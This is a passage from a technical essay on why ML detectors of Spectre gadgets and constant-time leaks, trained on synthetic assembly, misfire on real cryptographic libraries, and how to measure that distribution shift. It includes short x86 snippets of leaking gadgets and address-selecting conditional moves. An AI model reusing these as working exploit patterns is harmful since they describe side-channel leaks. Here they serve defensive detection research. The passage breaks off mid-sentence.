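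One of those leaks is particularly awkward for a classifier, because it uses a conditional move. Both fragments below select a value according to a secret bit:

```
      ; (a) load both values, then choose one
      mov    rax, [rsi]
      mov    r8, [rdx]
      test   edi, edi         ; secret bit
      cmovne rax, r8

      ; (b) choose an address, then load from it
      test   edi, edi         ; secret bit
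      cmovne rsi, rdx
      mov    rax, [rsi]
```

Fragment (a) is constant-time because it reads both locations whatever the bit is. Fragment (b) reads only one, and an attacker who watches the cache can tell which. On x86-64, LLVM turned BearSSL's masks into code like (b). A classifier that has learned to treat `cmov` as a sign of careful programming would misclassify (b).

Geimer and Maurice traced how LLVM stops BearSSL's RSA code from being constant-time. LLVM first simplifies the mask arithmetic into a single "select" operation, which is still harmless. An optimization called loop unswitching then turns the select into a branch and moves it out of the inner loop. With loop unswitching turned off, the step that converts loops to vector instructions produces a branch instead. With that off too, a late pass replaces the remaining `cmov` with a jump because the jump is predicted to be faster.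 The output was constant-time only with all three disabled. GCC caused fewer problems, mostly in code that uses C's `a ? b : c` operator.

Compilers can also remove leaks by accident. Among the small building blocks that Gerlach and colleagues tested, 33% of samples leaked after compilation although the C source looked safe, and 56% of samples with leaky source became safe. A corpus labelled from the C source would therefore contain many wrong labels.

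Of the eleven libraries that *Protecting Cryptographic Libraries against Side-Channel and Code-Reuse Attacks* compares, only Botan and Mbed TLS test their compiled code for constant-time behaviour during development, so few would notice if a compiler broke it. Even so, Botan had 5,499 of the issues flagged by Schneider and colleagues, 4,221 of them on MIPS. Compiler support may eventually help. Alexandre (2025), in *Constant-Time Coding Support in LLVM*, argues for protecting cryptographic code in the compiler itself, and *FreeSBee* (2026) presents a compiler pass that enforces constant-time execution, so far validated on one test application that uses AES. If such tools are widely adopted, the assembly in libraries will change again.

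### The differences by type of shift

The table below uses the definitions from the first section and takes x to be the window that the classifier reads.

| Difference | Type of shift | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hand-written ordering and register use | covariate | The sequences are rare in the corpus, but whether a given sequence leaks doesn't depend on who wrote it. |
| AES, vector and carry-chain instructions | covariate | Only their frequency changes. |
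| Unrolled loops and long functions | covariate, plus concept | Repetitive windows become common, and the facts that decide the label end up outside the window more often. |
| Windows and Unix versions | concept | The same register carries a different argument, so it may hold an attacker's index in one and a fixed length in the other. |
| Versions chosen at run time | covariate, sometimes concept | Each version adds new code. For AES the protection can also depend on the machine. |
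| Masks and conditional moves | covariate, sometimes concept | The idioms are rare in the corpus. If the window ends at a `cmov` that picks an address, the load that leaks is missing. |
| Leaks introduced by the compiler | concept if labels come from source code, otherwise covariate | Source labels can mark leaking assembly as safe. Labels taken from the assembly itself don't have this problem. |
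| Rarity of vulnerable code | label | The builder of a corpus chooses the share of vulnerable examples. |
| Secrecy or attacker control decided elsewhere | concept | Identical windows have different labels, in proportions that differ between corpus and library. |

A real library has all of these differences at once, so no single correction will handle them. The difference in the last row is the hardest to correct, because more windows of the same kind don't supply the missing information.

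### Identical windows with opposite labels

Suppose this is everything the classifier sees:

```
      cmp   rcx, [table1_size]
      jae   done
      movzx eax, byte [r8+rcx]    ; read table1
      shl   eax, 9
      movzx eax, byte [r9+rax]    ; read table2
      xor   [r10], al
done:
```

The window looks like a Spectre gadget, but whether it is one depends on `rcx`, which is set 30 lines earlier. In routine A, the instruction that sets it is `mov ecx, [rdi+4]`, where `rdi` points to a message from the network. An attacker can send an index far beyond the end of `table1`, so the window is a working gadget. In routine B, the instruction is `mov ecx, 5`. The table has more than five entries and its contents are public. Misprediction does no harm because `rcx` is 5 on either path.

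The two windows are the same token for token, so any classifier must give them the same score. The best it can do is to learn how often this window is vulnerable. Write w for the window and z for the origin of the value in `rcx`. Then

p(y = 1 | w) = Σ_z p(y = 1 | w, z) · p(z | w)

The first factor is the same everywhere, because a window is a gadget when its index comes from the network and isn't one when the index is fixed. If the classifier could read both the window w and the index's origin z, a change in how often each origin occurs would be a pure covariate shift. Because it reads only w, that change is a concept shift: the second factor changes the probability that a given window is a gadget.

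Suppose the synthetic corpus has 1,000 copies of this window, of which 980 take the index from a message and 20 use a fixed one. A generator whose seeds all assume an attacker would produce roughly this split. Suppose also that a library has 50 copies, of which 4 take the index from a message and 30 use a fixed one. The other 16 are of a third kind, routine C, which also executes `mov ecx, [rdi+4]`, but with `rdi` pointing to the library's own settings, which are valid and which the attacker cannot change.

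| What the classifier reads | Vulnerable in the corpus | Vulnerable in the library |
| --- | --- | --- |
| the window alone | 98% | 8% |
| a longer window with `mov ecx, 5` | 0% | 0% |
| a longer window with `mov ecx, [rdi+4]` | 100% | 20% |
| the same, plus the fact that `rdi` points to a network message | 100% | 100% |
| the same, plus the fact that `rdi` points to internal settings | no examples | 0% |

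The longer window is enough to classify routine B. It isn't enough to distinguish A from C, because they differ in what the caller put into `rdi`. To tell them apart, the classifier needs a data-flow fact, a statement about where a value came from, which an analysis tool would have to trace across functions. Adding that fact removes the concept shift, but a covariate shift remains because the library has 16 examples of a kind that the corpus lacks.

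Extending the window is easy because FastSpec's model already accepts 250 tokens, about 70 lines. But long stretches of library code are less likely than short ones to resemble anything in the corpus, so a longer window removes some concept shift but adds covariate shift.

Data-flow analysis needs some initial facts. *VellSSLH* (2026), which adds Spectre protection to C code as LLVM compiles it, requires the programmer to mark each input as public or secret and infers the rest. It sorts values into three groups: public in any execution, secret in any execution, and public normally but possibly secret after a misprediction. The byte that routine A loads from `table1` belongs in the last group, the only one that needs the extra protection. Tagging every register with its group would give a classifier much information that the window leaves out. But someone must supply the initial markings for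 each library, and errors in the tracing would become errors in the classifier's input.

### Shared code lineage

Scanning several libraries covers less of the target distribution than the number of libraries suggests, because developers often copy cryptographic code. BoringSSL's *x86 64 xlate* (2026), the script that converts assembly formats in Google's fork of OpenSSL, still carries OpenSSL's copyright notice for 2005 to 2016. Developers also copy code within a library. The comments in the RC4 and MD5 script describe its RC4 instructions as virtually identical to those in another OpenSSL file, which draws heavily on code from Intel engineers.

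Bin Junaid (2026), in *Static Detection of Post-Quantum Cryptographic Algorithms in Stripped Binaries*, an independent researcher's preprint, makes the problem measurable for one algorithm. ML-KEM is a method for agreeing on keys that should withstand quantum computers, standardized in 2024. Its arithmetic uses 128 fixed constants, which take up 256 bytes. They survive compilation and the removal of function names, and implementations differ in how many tables of such constants they store:

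| ML-KEM implementation in the corpus | Tables | Bytes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kyber reference code (C) | 1 | 256 |
| Go standard library | 2 | 512 |
| RustCrypto | 2 | 512 |
| BoringSSL | 3 | 768 |

So four compiled implementations fall into three lineages, although the abstract refers to four. Two other well-known collections, liboqs and PQClean, derive from the C reference code. Testing a detector on the reference code, liboqs and PQClean would therefore cover three libraries but not three independent samples of ML-KEM code.

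Bin Junaid also searched 6,224 files on an ordinary Linux system and found ML-KEM in 24 of them. Half were the same programs reached by a second path, which left twelve programs from two lineages. The SSH program had the single table of the C reference code, while the container tools, including docker and containerd, all inherited the same code from Go's standard library. A detector that misclassifies that code would make the same mistake in every container tool, so the effective sample size is closer to two than to twelve.

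Counting tables is only a rough guide to shared code, however. Go's version and RustCrypto's have identical constants because both follow the published standard, but different people wrote them in different languages, so their instructions may have little in common. The tables are also in the data section of the file, which a window classifier doesn't read. Grouping a test set properly would require comparing the instructions, along with the copyright notices and comments in the source.

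Even close copies of an implementation need separate labels. Many libraries use poly1305-donna, an implementation of the Poly1305 authentication code, and Schneider and colleagues found no compiler that made it leak. But when they made edits that looked harmless, such as moving the masking step into its own function, compilers introduced leaks.

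## How the differences become false alarms and missed vulnerabilities

Unfamiliar library code causes an error only when its score falls on the wrong side of the alarm threshold. The classifier scores code incorrectly when it relies on a pattern that predicts vulnerabilities only in the synthetic corpus, can't represent an instruction, or has to guess about code unlike anything in its training set. Even when it ranks vulnerable code above safe code, a badly placed threshold still causes errors.

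### Clues that hold only in the corpus

The origin of the code is one clue that predicts the labels in FastSpec's corpus without having anything to do with leaking. The `lfence` instruction may be another, because it is among those that Tol and colleagues insert at random. Their attack test removes a mutant if the `lfence` stops the leak, but keeps it if the `lfence` comes after the leak. Ordinary library code rarely contains the instruction at all. In the corpus, `lfence` may therefore point to a gadget, although in real code it usually means that someone has fixed one:

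```
      cmp    rcx, [table1_size]
      jae    done
      lfence                      ; stops the speculation
      movzx  eax, byte [r8+rcx]
      shl    eax, 9
      movzx  eax, byte [r9+rax]
```

A classifier with this shortcut would score the repaired code higher because of the repair, which could cause a false alarm.

Shortcuts can also make the classifier miss real gadgets. Without the `lfence`, the code above leaks, but it has none of the padding found in the training gadgets. If padding raised the training gadgets' scores, this gadget will score lower.

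### Instructions the model cannot represent

FastSpec maps every token outside its vocabulary to a single "unknown" token. Two instructions with opposite effects can then look identical. `serialize`, available on newer Intel processors, makes the processor finish all earlier instructions before it starts the next one, so it stops speculation. `vzeroall` clears the vector registers and stops nothing. Neither takes an operand:

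```
      ; (a) no leak
      jae    done
      serialize
      movzx  eax, byte [r8+rcx]

      ; (b) leak
      jae    done
      vzeroall
      movzx  eax, byte [r8+rcx]
```

If both instructions are missing from the vocabulary, (a) and (b) become the same token sequence and get the same score.

Tol and colleagues expect unknown instructions to have only a slight effect, because the classifier looks at a large window. That is plausible for one unknown instruction among twenty familiar ones, but less so for the unrolled multiplication described earlier, where `mulx`, `adcx` and `adox` repeat for 48 lines. If none of the three is in the vocabulary (this depends on which Linux libraries were in the training set), an 80-token window contains about 14 unknown tokens and no instruction names, only registers, punctuation and placeholders.

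Other models split an unfamiliar word into familiar fragments. *Software Vulnerability Detection Using a Lightweight Graph Neural Network* (Farmer, Ufuktepe and colleagues, 2026) uses such a tokenizer for C code. Applied to assembly, it might split `vpclmulqdq`, a carry-less multiplication instruction that speeds up authenticated encryption, into `vp`, `cl`, `mul` and `qdq`. This keeps some information, but `cl` is also the name of a register and `mul` is a different kind of multiplication. Splitting also produces more tokens, so a fixed-length window covers fewer instructions.

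### Guesses where there is no training data

The softmax formula returns a score for any input, including code that resembles nothing in the corpus. Hash functions such as SHA-256 read their input with the most significant byte first. An unoptimized build may do this one byte at a time:

```
      movzx  eax, byte [rdi]      ; first byte of the message
      shl    eax, 24
      movzx  ecx, byte [rdi+1]    ; second byte
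      shl    ecx, 16
      or     eax, ecx
      movzx  ecx, byte [rdi+2]    ; third byte
      shl    ecx, 8
      or     eax, ecx
```

This code is harmless because the addresses don't depend on the data. But it has three pairs of `movzx` and `shl`, a pair that also occurs in the standard Spectre gadget. The shift amounts differ, but FastSpec replaces constants with a placeholder, which hides the difference.

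Imagine a very simple classifier that only counts these pairs. In its training set, every safe window has n = 0 pairs and every gadget has n = 1. The score depends only on the difference d = a_1 − a_0, and at least two rules fit the training data equally well:

| Rule | Score at n = 0 | Score at n = 1 | Score at n = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| d = 6n − 3 | 0.05 | 0.95 | above 0.9999 |
| d = 3 − 6\|n − 1\| | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.0001 |

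The first rule raises a confident false alarm on the byte-reading code, and the second confidently classifies it as safe. No training example shows which rule is right. A real network has far more inputs, but gaps in its training corpus leave the same ambiguity.

Differences in function length can also cause missed vulnerabilities. The graph network of Dursunoglu and Sulkalar computes a vector for each instruction and averages the vectors over the whole function. Five vulnerable instructions make up a quarter of the average in a 20-instruction function, but only 1% in a 500-instruction function. A network trained only on short functions may not have learned to detect such a small signal.

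These gaps affect some corpora more than others. FastSpec's safe examples come from real libraries, so its training data probably includes code that reads a message byte by byte. The data includes no real gadgets, so FastSpec is more likely to miss a gadget than to raise a false alarm. In a corpus like Juliet, both the safe and the vulnerable examples are artificial, so a detector trained on it is prone to both errors.

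### A threshold that no longer fits

Suppose something about library code lowers d by 2 for every window. A gadget that would have scored 0.80 now scores 0.35, and a safe window that would have scored 0.10 now scores 0.015. The gadget still ranks above the safe window, so the AUC is unchanged. But the detector now misses the gadget at FastSpec's threshold of 0.48. A threshold of 0.2 would catch it again, but you would need labelled library code to know that.

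Tol and colleagues had such labels when they chose 0.48, the threshold that gave the best F1 on the OpenSSL functions. On those same functions, they report a false-positive rate of 0.04% and a recall of 98%. They used the same threshold on other software, including the chess program Crafty, where recall was 0.80 and precision only 0.23. Their reference labels came from SpecFuzz, a tool that runs a program on many inputs while simulating mispredicted branches, and it flagged 44 of Crafty's 207 functions. FastSpec must therefore have found about 35 of these and raised false alarms on roughly 117 of the other 163 functions, a false-positive rate of about 72%. Some of the 117 may be real gadgets that SpecFuzz never reached, but the rate is far higher than the 0.04% reported for OpenSSL.

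Long functions could account for part of it, since one window is enough to flag a function. If a safe window has probability f of reaching the threshold, and the windows are independent, a safe function with k windows raises a false alarm with probability

1 − (1 − f)^k

If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of safe windows and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a safe function is 10% for ten windows and 63% for a hundred. Overlapping windows aren't independent, so the real increase is slower, but a threshold chosen on short functions will still tend to be too low for long ones.

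### Separating rarity from shift

A detector's precision can also be much lower on a library than in testing without any covariate shift, because gadgets are rarer in the library. Suppose a detector has a recall of 0.98 and a false-positive rate of 0.02. On a test set of 1,000 gadgets and 1,000 non-gadgets, it finds 980 gadgets and raises 20 false alarms, so its precision is 98%. At the same rates, on a library with 100,000 windows, 50 of them gadgets, it finds 49 gadgets and raises 1,999 false alarms, so its precision is 2.4%.

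Next, suppose that covariate shift lowers the recall to 0.80 and raises the false-positive rate to 0.06:

| Examples | Shift | Gadgets found | False alarms | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 gadgets, 1,000 others | no | 980 | 20 | 98% |
| 1,000 gadgets, 1,000 others | yes | 800 | 60 | 93% |
| 50 gadgets, 99,950 others | no | 49 | 1,999 | 2.4% |
| 50 gadgets, 99,950 others | yes | 40 | 5,997 | 0.7% |

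In the library, the shift nearly triples the number of alarms, and the classifier finds nine fewer gadgets, although the shift hardly seems to matter on the balanced set. If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, checking them all takes about 1,000 hours instead of about 340.

The two effects separate neatly in the ratio of correct alarms to false ones:

true alarms / false alarms = (recall / false-positive rate) × (gadgets / non-gadgets)

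The odds that an alarm is correct equal the detector's recall divided by its false-positive rate, multiplied by the ratio of vulnerable to safe samples. The rarity of vulnerabilities in this library lowers that ratio from 1 to 1/1,999, and covariate shift lowers recall divided by false-positive rate from 49 to about 13. For half of the alarms in this library to be correct, a detector with a recall of 0.98 would need a false-positive rate of about 0.05%, about one-fortieth of its original rate.

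Precision can therefore drop between a synthetic test and a real one just because vulnerable examples are much more common in synthetic sets. About 62% of the programs in FormAI-v2, the collection that Petingola drew on, are labelled vulnerable. F1 can drop for the same reason, because it includes precision. In the example above, rarity alone lowers F1 from 0.98 to 0.05.

A detector can score poorly even when it is trained and tested on the same kind of real code. *VulDec* (Grasso, Liguori and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 59,000 pairs of C functions and their assembly, with the assembly taken from official Debian packages. One language model reconstructs C from the assembly, and another looks for vulnerabilities in the reconstructed code. On a test set from the same distribution, with 3% of functions vulnerable, the detectors reached a macro F1 of 0.61. Macro F1 is the average of the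 F1 scores for the two classes, and labelling every function safe would give 0.49. If the F1 for safe functions were perfect, a macro F1 of 0.61 would mean an F1 of 0.22 for vulnerable ones. A low F1 on a real library therefore does not by itself show that synthetic training data is the cause.

### Losses measured on source code

Most of the measurements concern C, C++ or Python source code. *Learning to map source code to software vulnerability using code-as-a-graph* (Suneja, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) reports F1 scores from training and testing separately on each of three datasets, each split 80/10/10. The F1 was 0.99 on s-bAbI (generated C programs with buffer overflows), 0.87 on Juliet and 0.5 on Draper, which combines Juliet with real functions from Debian and GitHub. Because of the separate training, these scores don't measure how a model trained on synthetic code performs on real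 code.

The results show that Draper is harder, but there are several possible reasons. Its labels came largely from static analysers, so some are probably wrong. Vulnerable functions are also rarer, at about 10% compared with 25% in Juliet and half in s-bAbI. If the model's precision and recall on Juliet were both 0.87, the lower share alone would reduce F1 to about 0.77, which leaves most of the drop unexplained. A coin toss would have an F1 of about 0.17 on Draper, so Suneja and colleagues are too harsh when they call the results little better than a coin toss.

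Farmer and colleagues tested transfer by training VulGNN, a small graph neural network, on 33,360 Juliet functions and testing it on real functions from DiverseVul, a dataset that takes its labels from commits fixing vulnerabilities. They repeated the training with 10%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of DiverseVul's 419,164 training functions added. Accuracy was 62% with Juliet alone and rose to 90% when 10% of the real functions, about 42,000, were added. F1 rose from 31% with 10% of the real functions to almost 40% with 40% of them.

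Accuracy is a poor guide here because only about 8% of DiverseVul's functions are vulnerable, and labelling every function safe would score 92%. The Juliet-only model scored 62%, which means it was wrong on 38% of the functions. Missed vulnerabilities can account for at most 8 of those 38 percentage points, so the model must have raised false alarms on at least 32% of safe functions. Its F1 can't have been higher than about 29%. Flagging 36% of functions at random would also give 62% accuracy, so the model may have learned very little that applied to real code.

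It's less clear how much of the improvement came from the added code being real, because the training set also more than doubled at the 10% step. Farmer and colleagues weighted the classes to compensate for the changing share of vulnerable functions, but they did not correct for the amount of data. A cleaner comparison would replace Juliet functions with real ones while keeping the total at 33,360.

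A model trained on real code can also perform worse on real projects it has not seen. VulGNN's F1 was 18% on 95 held-out projects, compared with 40% on a random split. The reported rates imply that about 3.7% of functions in the held-out projects are vulnerable. At that prevalence, the random split's recall and false-positive rate would give an F1 of about 28%. The rest of the drop comes from recall, which fell from 45% to 21%, while the false-positive rate improved from 6.6% to 4.1%. OpenSSL would be an unseen project for most detectors, so some loss is likely even without synthetic training data.

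Cázares (2026), in *Routing Ceilings Are Domain-Independent*, tested three language models on Python code without training them. Each model received either a plain prompt or one with a "cheatsheet", a list of typical patterns of the flaw. He wrote the cheatsheets by hand from the synthetic training examples. The real code came from VUDENC, a collection of Python fragments from commits that fixed vulnerabilities, with 15 vulnerable and 15 harmless samples per test. The table shows F1 with the plain prompt, followed by F1 with the first version of the cheatsheet:

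| Code and flaw | GPT-OSS-120B | Llama-3.3-70B | Gemma-4-31B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| synthetic, hard-coded passwords | 90.9% → 100% | 75.0% → 100% | 100% → 94.7% |
| real, SQL injection | 61.5% → 48.9% | 63.4% → 50.0% | 44.4% → 40.0% |
| real, path traversal | 64.3% → 58.0% | 71.8% → 66.7% | 100% → 71.4% |

Comparing the first row with the other two mixes different flaws. Cázares had no synthetic examples of SQL injection or path traversal, so he used the scores for hard-coded passwords as a stand-in, and he acknowledges that the sets aren't matched. His largest reported loss, 58 points for a revised cheatsheet on SQL injection, depends on this stand-in, so it doesn't measure the loss from moving from synthetic to real code. The score didn't drop in one case, Gemma on path traversal with the plain prompt, although timeouts reduced Gemma's sample size in several tests.

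Comparisons within a row are more reliable because they concern the same flaw. On real code, the cheatsheet lowered F1 in all six cases, by between 4 and 29 points. This fits the shortcut explanation, and so does the error analysis, which found that the models flagged SQL queries assembled from pieces of text even when the inserted piece was a table name fixed by the developer. The revised cheatsheet, written to correct such errors, scored even lower, at 41.7% for GPT-OSS-120B on SQL injection. But the samples are tiny, and the models did badly even without a cheatsheet. Flagging everything in a balanced set gives an F1 of 66.7%, which is higher than any of the SQL injection scores.

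None of these studies isolates covariate shift. *Towards Making Deep Learning-based Vulnerability Detectors Robust* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2021) comes closest. It used an automatic tool to rewrite C programs in eight ways that preserve their behavior, such as splitting a function in two. A manual check of 200 rewritten vulnerable programs found the vulnerabilities still there. Even so, the false-negative rate (one minus recall) of the detector SySeVR rose from 9.9% to 68.1%, and its false-positive rate rose from 7.0% to 19.9%. These changes were meant as attacks, so they may be harsher than ordinary differences between codebases, but they show that style alone can cause large errors. The shift in the worked example is mild by comparison.

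### What carries over to assembly

The size of these losses doesn't carry over to assembly, because compilation removes some differences and creates others. Li and colleagues' tool turned `for` loops into `while` loops, for instance, and a compiler will often produce the same assembly for both. Variable names disappear from a binary without debugging information, so a classifier can't use them as shortcuts. Switching a compiler from `-O0` to `-O2`, however, changes almost every line of assembly without changing the source. The flaws also differ, since cryptography libraries rarely use SQL and none of the source-code studies covered Spectre gadgets or constant-time violations.

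The mechanisms should carry over to binaries, since any classifier can pick up a shortcut or extrapolate badly. Only tests on binaries can show whether they do comparable damage there, and few exist.

In *When Machine Learning Meets Vulnerability Discovery*, Arasteh and Hauser (2025) trained two detectors on Juliet binaries and tested both on 24 vulnerable functions from Debian packages. Bin2vec, which examines a whole function at a time, found 2. BinHunter, which examines only the parts of a function related to a possible vulnerability, found 17. The 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is about 2% to 26% for Bin2vec and 51% to 85% for BinHunter, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

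Arasteh and Hauser attribute the benefit of cutting away unrelated code to function length. Juliet's functions are small and real ones are often large, so the cut makes a real function look more like a training example. They also suspect that a classifier trained on whole functions mostly learns what the functions do instead of what makes them vulnerable. Narrower input isn't always better, however. SySeVR also reads only selected parts of a program, and when Li and colleagues tested it on a set that included the rewritten programs, its miss rate was about 21 percentage points higher than that of detectors that read whole functions, though it raised fewer false alarms.

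BinHunter's count of 17 may be optimistic, because Arasteh and Hauser say they first tested the classifier at the exact location of each bug, which a user scanning an unknown library wouldn't know. The figures also count only vulnerable functions, so a tool that flagged every function would have found all 24. Both detectors look for ordinary bugs, so for Spectre gadgets, BinHunter's result suggests only that some knowledge can transfer from artificial binaries to real ones and that the choice of input matters a great deal.

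## Measuring the shift before real code is labelled

Labelling library code takes a lot of work, but the code itself is free to download. With a synthetic corpus and an unlabelled library, you can measure how far p(x) has moved before checking any alarms. Checking whether p(y | x) has also moved requires labels, so the distance between the two input distributions is only a limited guide to the detector's errors.

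### One pipeline for both corpora

The corpus and the library need the same disassembler, tokenizer and window length, or the comparison will partly measure differences between the tools. For example, spelling the same instruction `movl` in one and `mov` in the other could make two copies of the same program look different. The safest approach is to convert both to binaries and then disassemble them with the same program.

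It also helps to compare OpenSSL separately with FastSpec's safe examples and with its generated gadgets, because it may be close to the safe examples and far from the gadgets. The distance to the safe examples matters for false alarms. The distance to the gadgets is harder to interpret, because nearly all of OpenSSL is safe and would differ from the gadgets even if the generator were perfect.

A distance between the synthetic corpus and real code is hard to interpret without other distances to compare it with. The distance between two random halves of the corpus shows how much chance alone produces, and the distance between two real libraries, such as OpenSSL and BearSSL, shows how much ordinary projects differ. If the corpus is hardly farther from OpenSSL than BearSSL is, its synthetic origin is probably not the main problem.

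### Instruction frequencies and unseen sequences

The simplest comparison counts instruction names. Let P(i) be the share of instruction i in the corpus, Q(i) its share in the library, and M(i) the average of the two. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(i) log₂(P(i) / M(i)) + ½ Σ Q(i) log₂(Q(i) / M(i))

It is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if the two sides have no instruction in common. The better-known Kullback-Leibler divergence of Q from P compares the two directly, without the average, and becomes infinite as soon as the library uses one instruction that the corpus lacks. Here is an invented example with four groups of instructions:

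| Instructions | Corpus | Library | Contribution to the JSD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| moves, loads and stores | 50% | 40% | 0.004 |
| ordinary arithmetic and logic | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| comparisons and jumps | 20% | 5% | 0.035 |
| carry chains, AES and vectors | 0% | 25% | 0.125 |

The total is 0.164, and three quarters of it comes from the last row. The sum therefore shows straight away which instructions are responsible.

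Frequencies ignore order, however. Moving an `lfence` from just after a bounds check to the end of the function reopens the leak without changing any frequency. The next step is to count n-grams, here runs of n consecutive instruction names, and to compute

U_n = (n-grams in the library that never occur in the corpus) / (all n-grams in the library)

Counting repeats can greatly change the number of unseen 3-grams. The unrolled multiplication described earlier has 48 lines, which give 46 overlapping 3-grams. If the corpus lacks `mulx`, all 46 are unseen, but only three are distinct. Counting repeats is better for predicting a detector's behaviour because the detector scores every window.

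Unseen n-grams matter because corrections for covariate shift only work where the corpus has some data. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, include in the covariate-shift assumption that every input that can occur in the target must also be possible in the source. Nobody can check this for whole windows, because the same 80-token window rarely occurs twice. Short n-grams are a rough substitute, but they overstate how well FastSpec's corpus covers real code, because its random padding lowers U_n.

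### Comparing learned representations

Counting treats `adc` and `adcx` as unrelated. A neural network may have learned that they do similar things, so the next comparison uses the vectors that a network computes for each window. Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, asks whether windows resemble others from their own side more than they resemble windows from the other side. For corpus vectors x and library vectors y,

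MMD² = mean k(x, x′) + mean k(y, y′) − 2 · mean k(x, y)

k(u, v) = exp(−‖u − v‖² / σ)

The kernel k is 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 for distant ones. If the average similarity is 0.60 within the corpus, 0.50 within the library and 0.40 between them, MMD² is 0.60 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.40 = 0.30. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) sets σ to the median distance between points in the combined data and uses a permutation test to check whether a value could be due to chance. The test shuffles the windows between the corpus and the library many times and recomputes the MMD each time. If 3 of 1,000 shuffles give an MMD at least as large as the original, the p-value is about 0.003.

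MMD takes a lot of computation on large samples because it compares pairs of windows. A thousand windows each from the synthetic and real code require about two million kernel values, and Rabanser and colleagues stopped at 1,000 target samples for this reason.

A cheaper option is to run the existing detector on both sides and compare its scores. In Rabanser and colleagues' experiments, which used images and artificial shifts, the outputs of an already trained classifier were the best basis for detecting a shift. A detector with two classes has only one independent output, so the comparison reduces to the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic

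Z = max over z of |F_S(z) − F_T(z)|

where F_S(z) and F_T(z) are the shares of corpus and library windows that score at most z. If 90% of the corpus's safe windows score below 0.1 but only 70% of library windows do, Z is about 0.2 or more.

This test measures the scores that trigger alarms, but it misses any shift that leaves them unchanged. A gadget written with unfamiliar instructions may score 0.01, like thousands of safe windows. The vectors inside the network keep more information. One can run the same test on each of their 64 coordinates, but that many tests will produce some false findings by chance. The Bonferroni correction reduces these by dividing the usual 0.05 significance level by 64, giving a threshold of about 0.0008 for each test.

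### The classifier two-sample test

You can also train a second classifier to tell the corpus and the library apart. In *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016), the procedure has five steps:

1. Label every corpus window 0 and every library window 1, using equal numbers of each.
2. Shuffle them and set some aside.
3. Train a classifier on the rest to predict the origin of a window.
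4. Measure its accuracy on the windows set aside.
5. Calculate how likely that accuracy would be if the two distributions were the same.

I'll call this the domain classifier, to keep it apart from the vulnerability detector.

If the two distributions are the same, a domain classifier can beat 50% accuracy only by luck. Its accuracy on n held-out windows is then approximately normally distributed, with mean ½ and standard deviation 1 / (2√n).

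Suppose a domain classifier is 55% accurate on 1,000 held-out windows, half synthetic and half real. The standard deviation of the accuracy under guessing is 0.0158, so the result is 0.05 / 0.0158 = 3.2 standard errors above chance. Guessing would do this well less than once in a thousand tries. The shift is practically certain but small, since the classifier got 550 windows right where guessing would get about 500. *Goodness of fit by Neyman-Pearson testing* (2023) warns against confusing the accuracy with the p-value. The difference is obvious in large samples, since an accuracy of 50.5% on 100,000 windows is also 3.2 standard errors above chance.

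A test on a small sample can miss a real shift. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's power formula, a domain classifier with a true accuracy of 51% has only a 16% chance of a significant result (at the 5% level) on 1,000 windows, and needs about 25,000 for a 94% chance. A nonsignificant result on a small sample is therefore weak evidence that the corpus resembles the library.

The formula also assumes independent windows, which windows from one function are not. With ten windows per function and a correlation of 0.3 between their results, the formula given earlier reduces the effective sample size from 1,000 to 270, and the 3.2 standard errors become 1.6. All windows from one function and all mutants of one seed should go into the same part of the split, as in the detector's own test.

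If a classifier can tell synthetic code from real code with nearly 100% accuracy, the two hardly overlap, but many tiny differences can together produce that accuracy. *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) warns that this accuracy can be surprisingly high when the data have many dimensions. For example, if each of 64 independent, normally distributed features differs just enough to allow 55% accuracy by itself, the best classifier using all 64 reaches 84%.

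According to *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (2020), the classifier test is almost a special case of MMD in which the kernel is learned during training. The classifier's practical advantage is that its accuracy is easier to interpret than an MMD value.

### The proxy A-distance

Accuracy converts directly into a distance that appears in learning theory. The A-distance is twice the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any set from a chosen collection. Let A be the set of windows that the domain classifier assigns to the library. With equal numbers from each side, its error rate is

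e = ½ [P_S(A) + 1 − P_T(A)]

so P_T(A) − P_S(A) = 1 − 2e, and doubling this gives

proxy A-distance = 2(1 − 2e)

The result is 0 for guessing (e = 0.5), 0.2 for the 55% example, 1.8 at e = 0.05 and 2 for perfect separation. This result is only a proxy because training rarely finds the best possible classifier, so the true distance may be larger. It also depends on the type of classifier, since a neural network may separate two corpora that a linear model can't. Distances are therefore comparable only if they come from the same kind of domain classifier.

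Biringa and colleagues have in effect run this test on FastSpec's gadgets and Linux library code. If their logistic regression's F1 of 0.999 corresponds to an error of about 0.1%, the proxy A-distance is 1.996, almost the maximum, though part of that distance may come from the leak in the gadgets.

### Finding the features responsible

A distance of 1.8 could come from AES instructions, unrolled loops or a disassembler setting, and each needs a different response. The domain classifier can help find the cause. If it is a linear model, its largest weights point to the tokens that best distinguish synthetic code from real code. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) notes that competitors on the data-science site Kaggle use the same technique, called "adversarial validation", to find features that differ between training and test data.

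The next step is to remove the suspected feature from both the synthetic and the real code and train the domain classifier again. If standardizing the spelling of `mov` lowers its accuracy from 95% to 60%, most of the measured shift was formatting. If the accuracy stays at 95%, other features are enough to separate the two sets and still need to be identified.

The windows that the domain classifier most confidently assigns to the library are also worth reading. Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling these windows and testing the detector on them. If it does badly, the shift is probably harmful. For a cryptography library, this test is better at finding false alarms than missed gadgets, because the hundred most unusual windows may well all be AES code that contains no gadgets. These windows are also extreme cases, so the detector's error rate on them doesn't represent its error rate on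 the whole library.

### Why a small distance does not guarantee a low error

In *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010), a theorem connects distance with error. Let h be a detector from a class H of possible classifiers, and let ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) be its error rates on source and target. Leaving out the allowance for finite samples, the bound is

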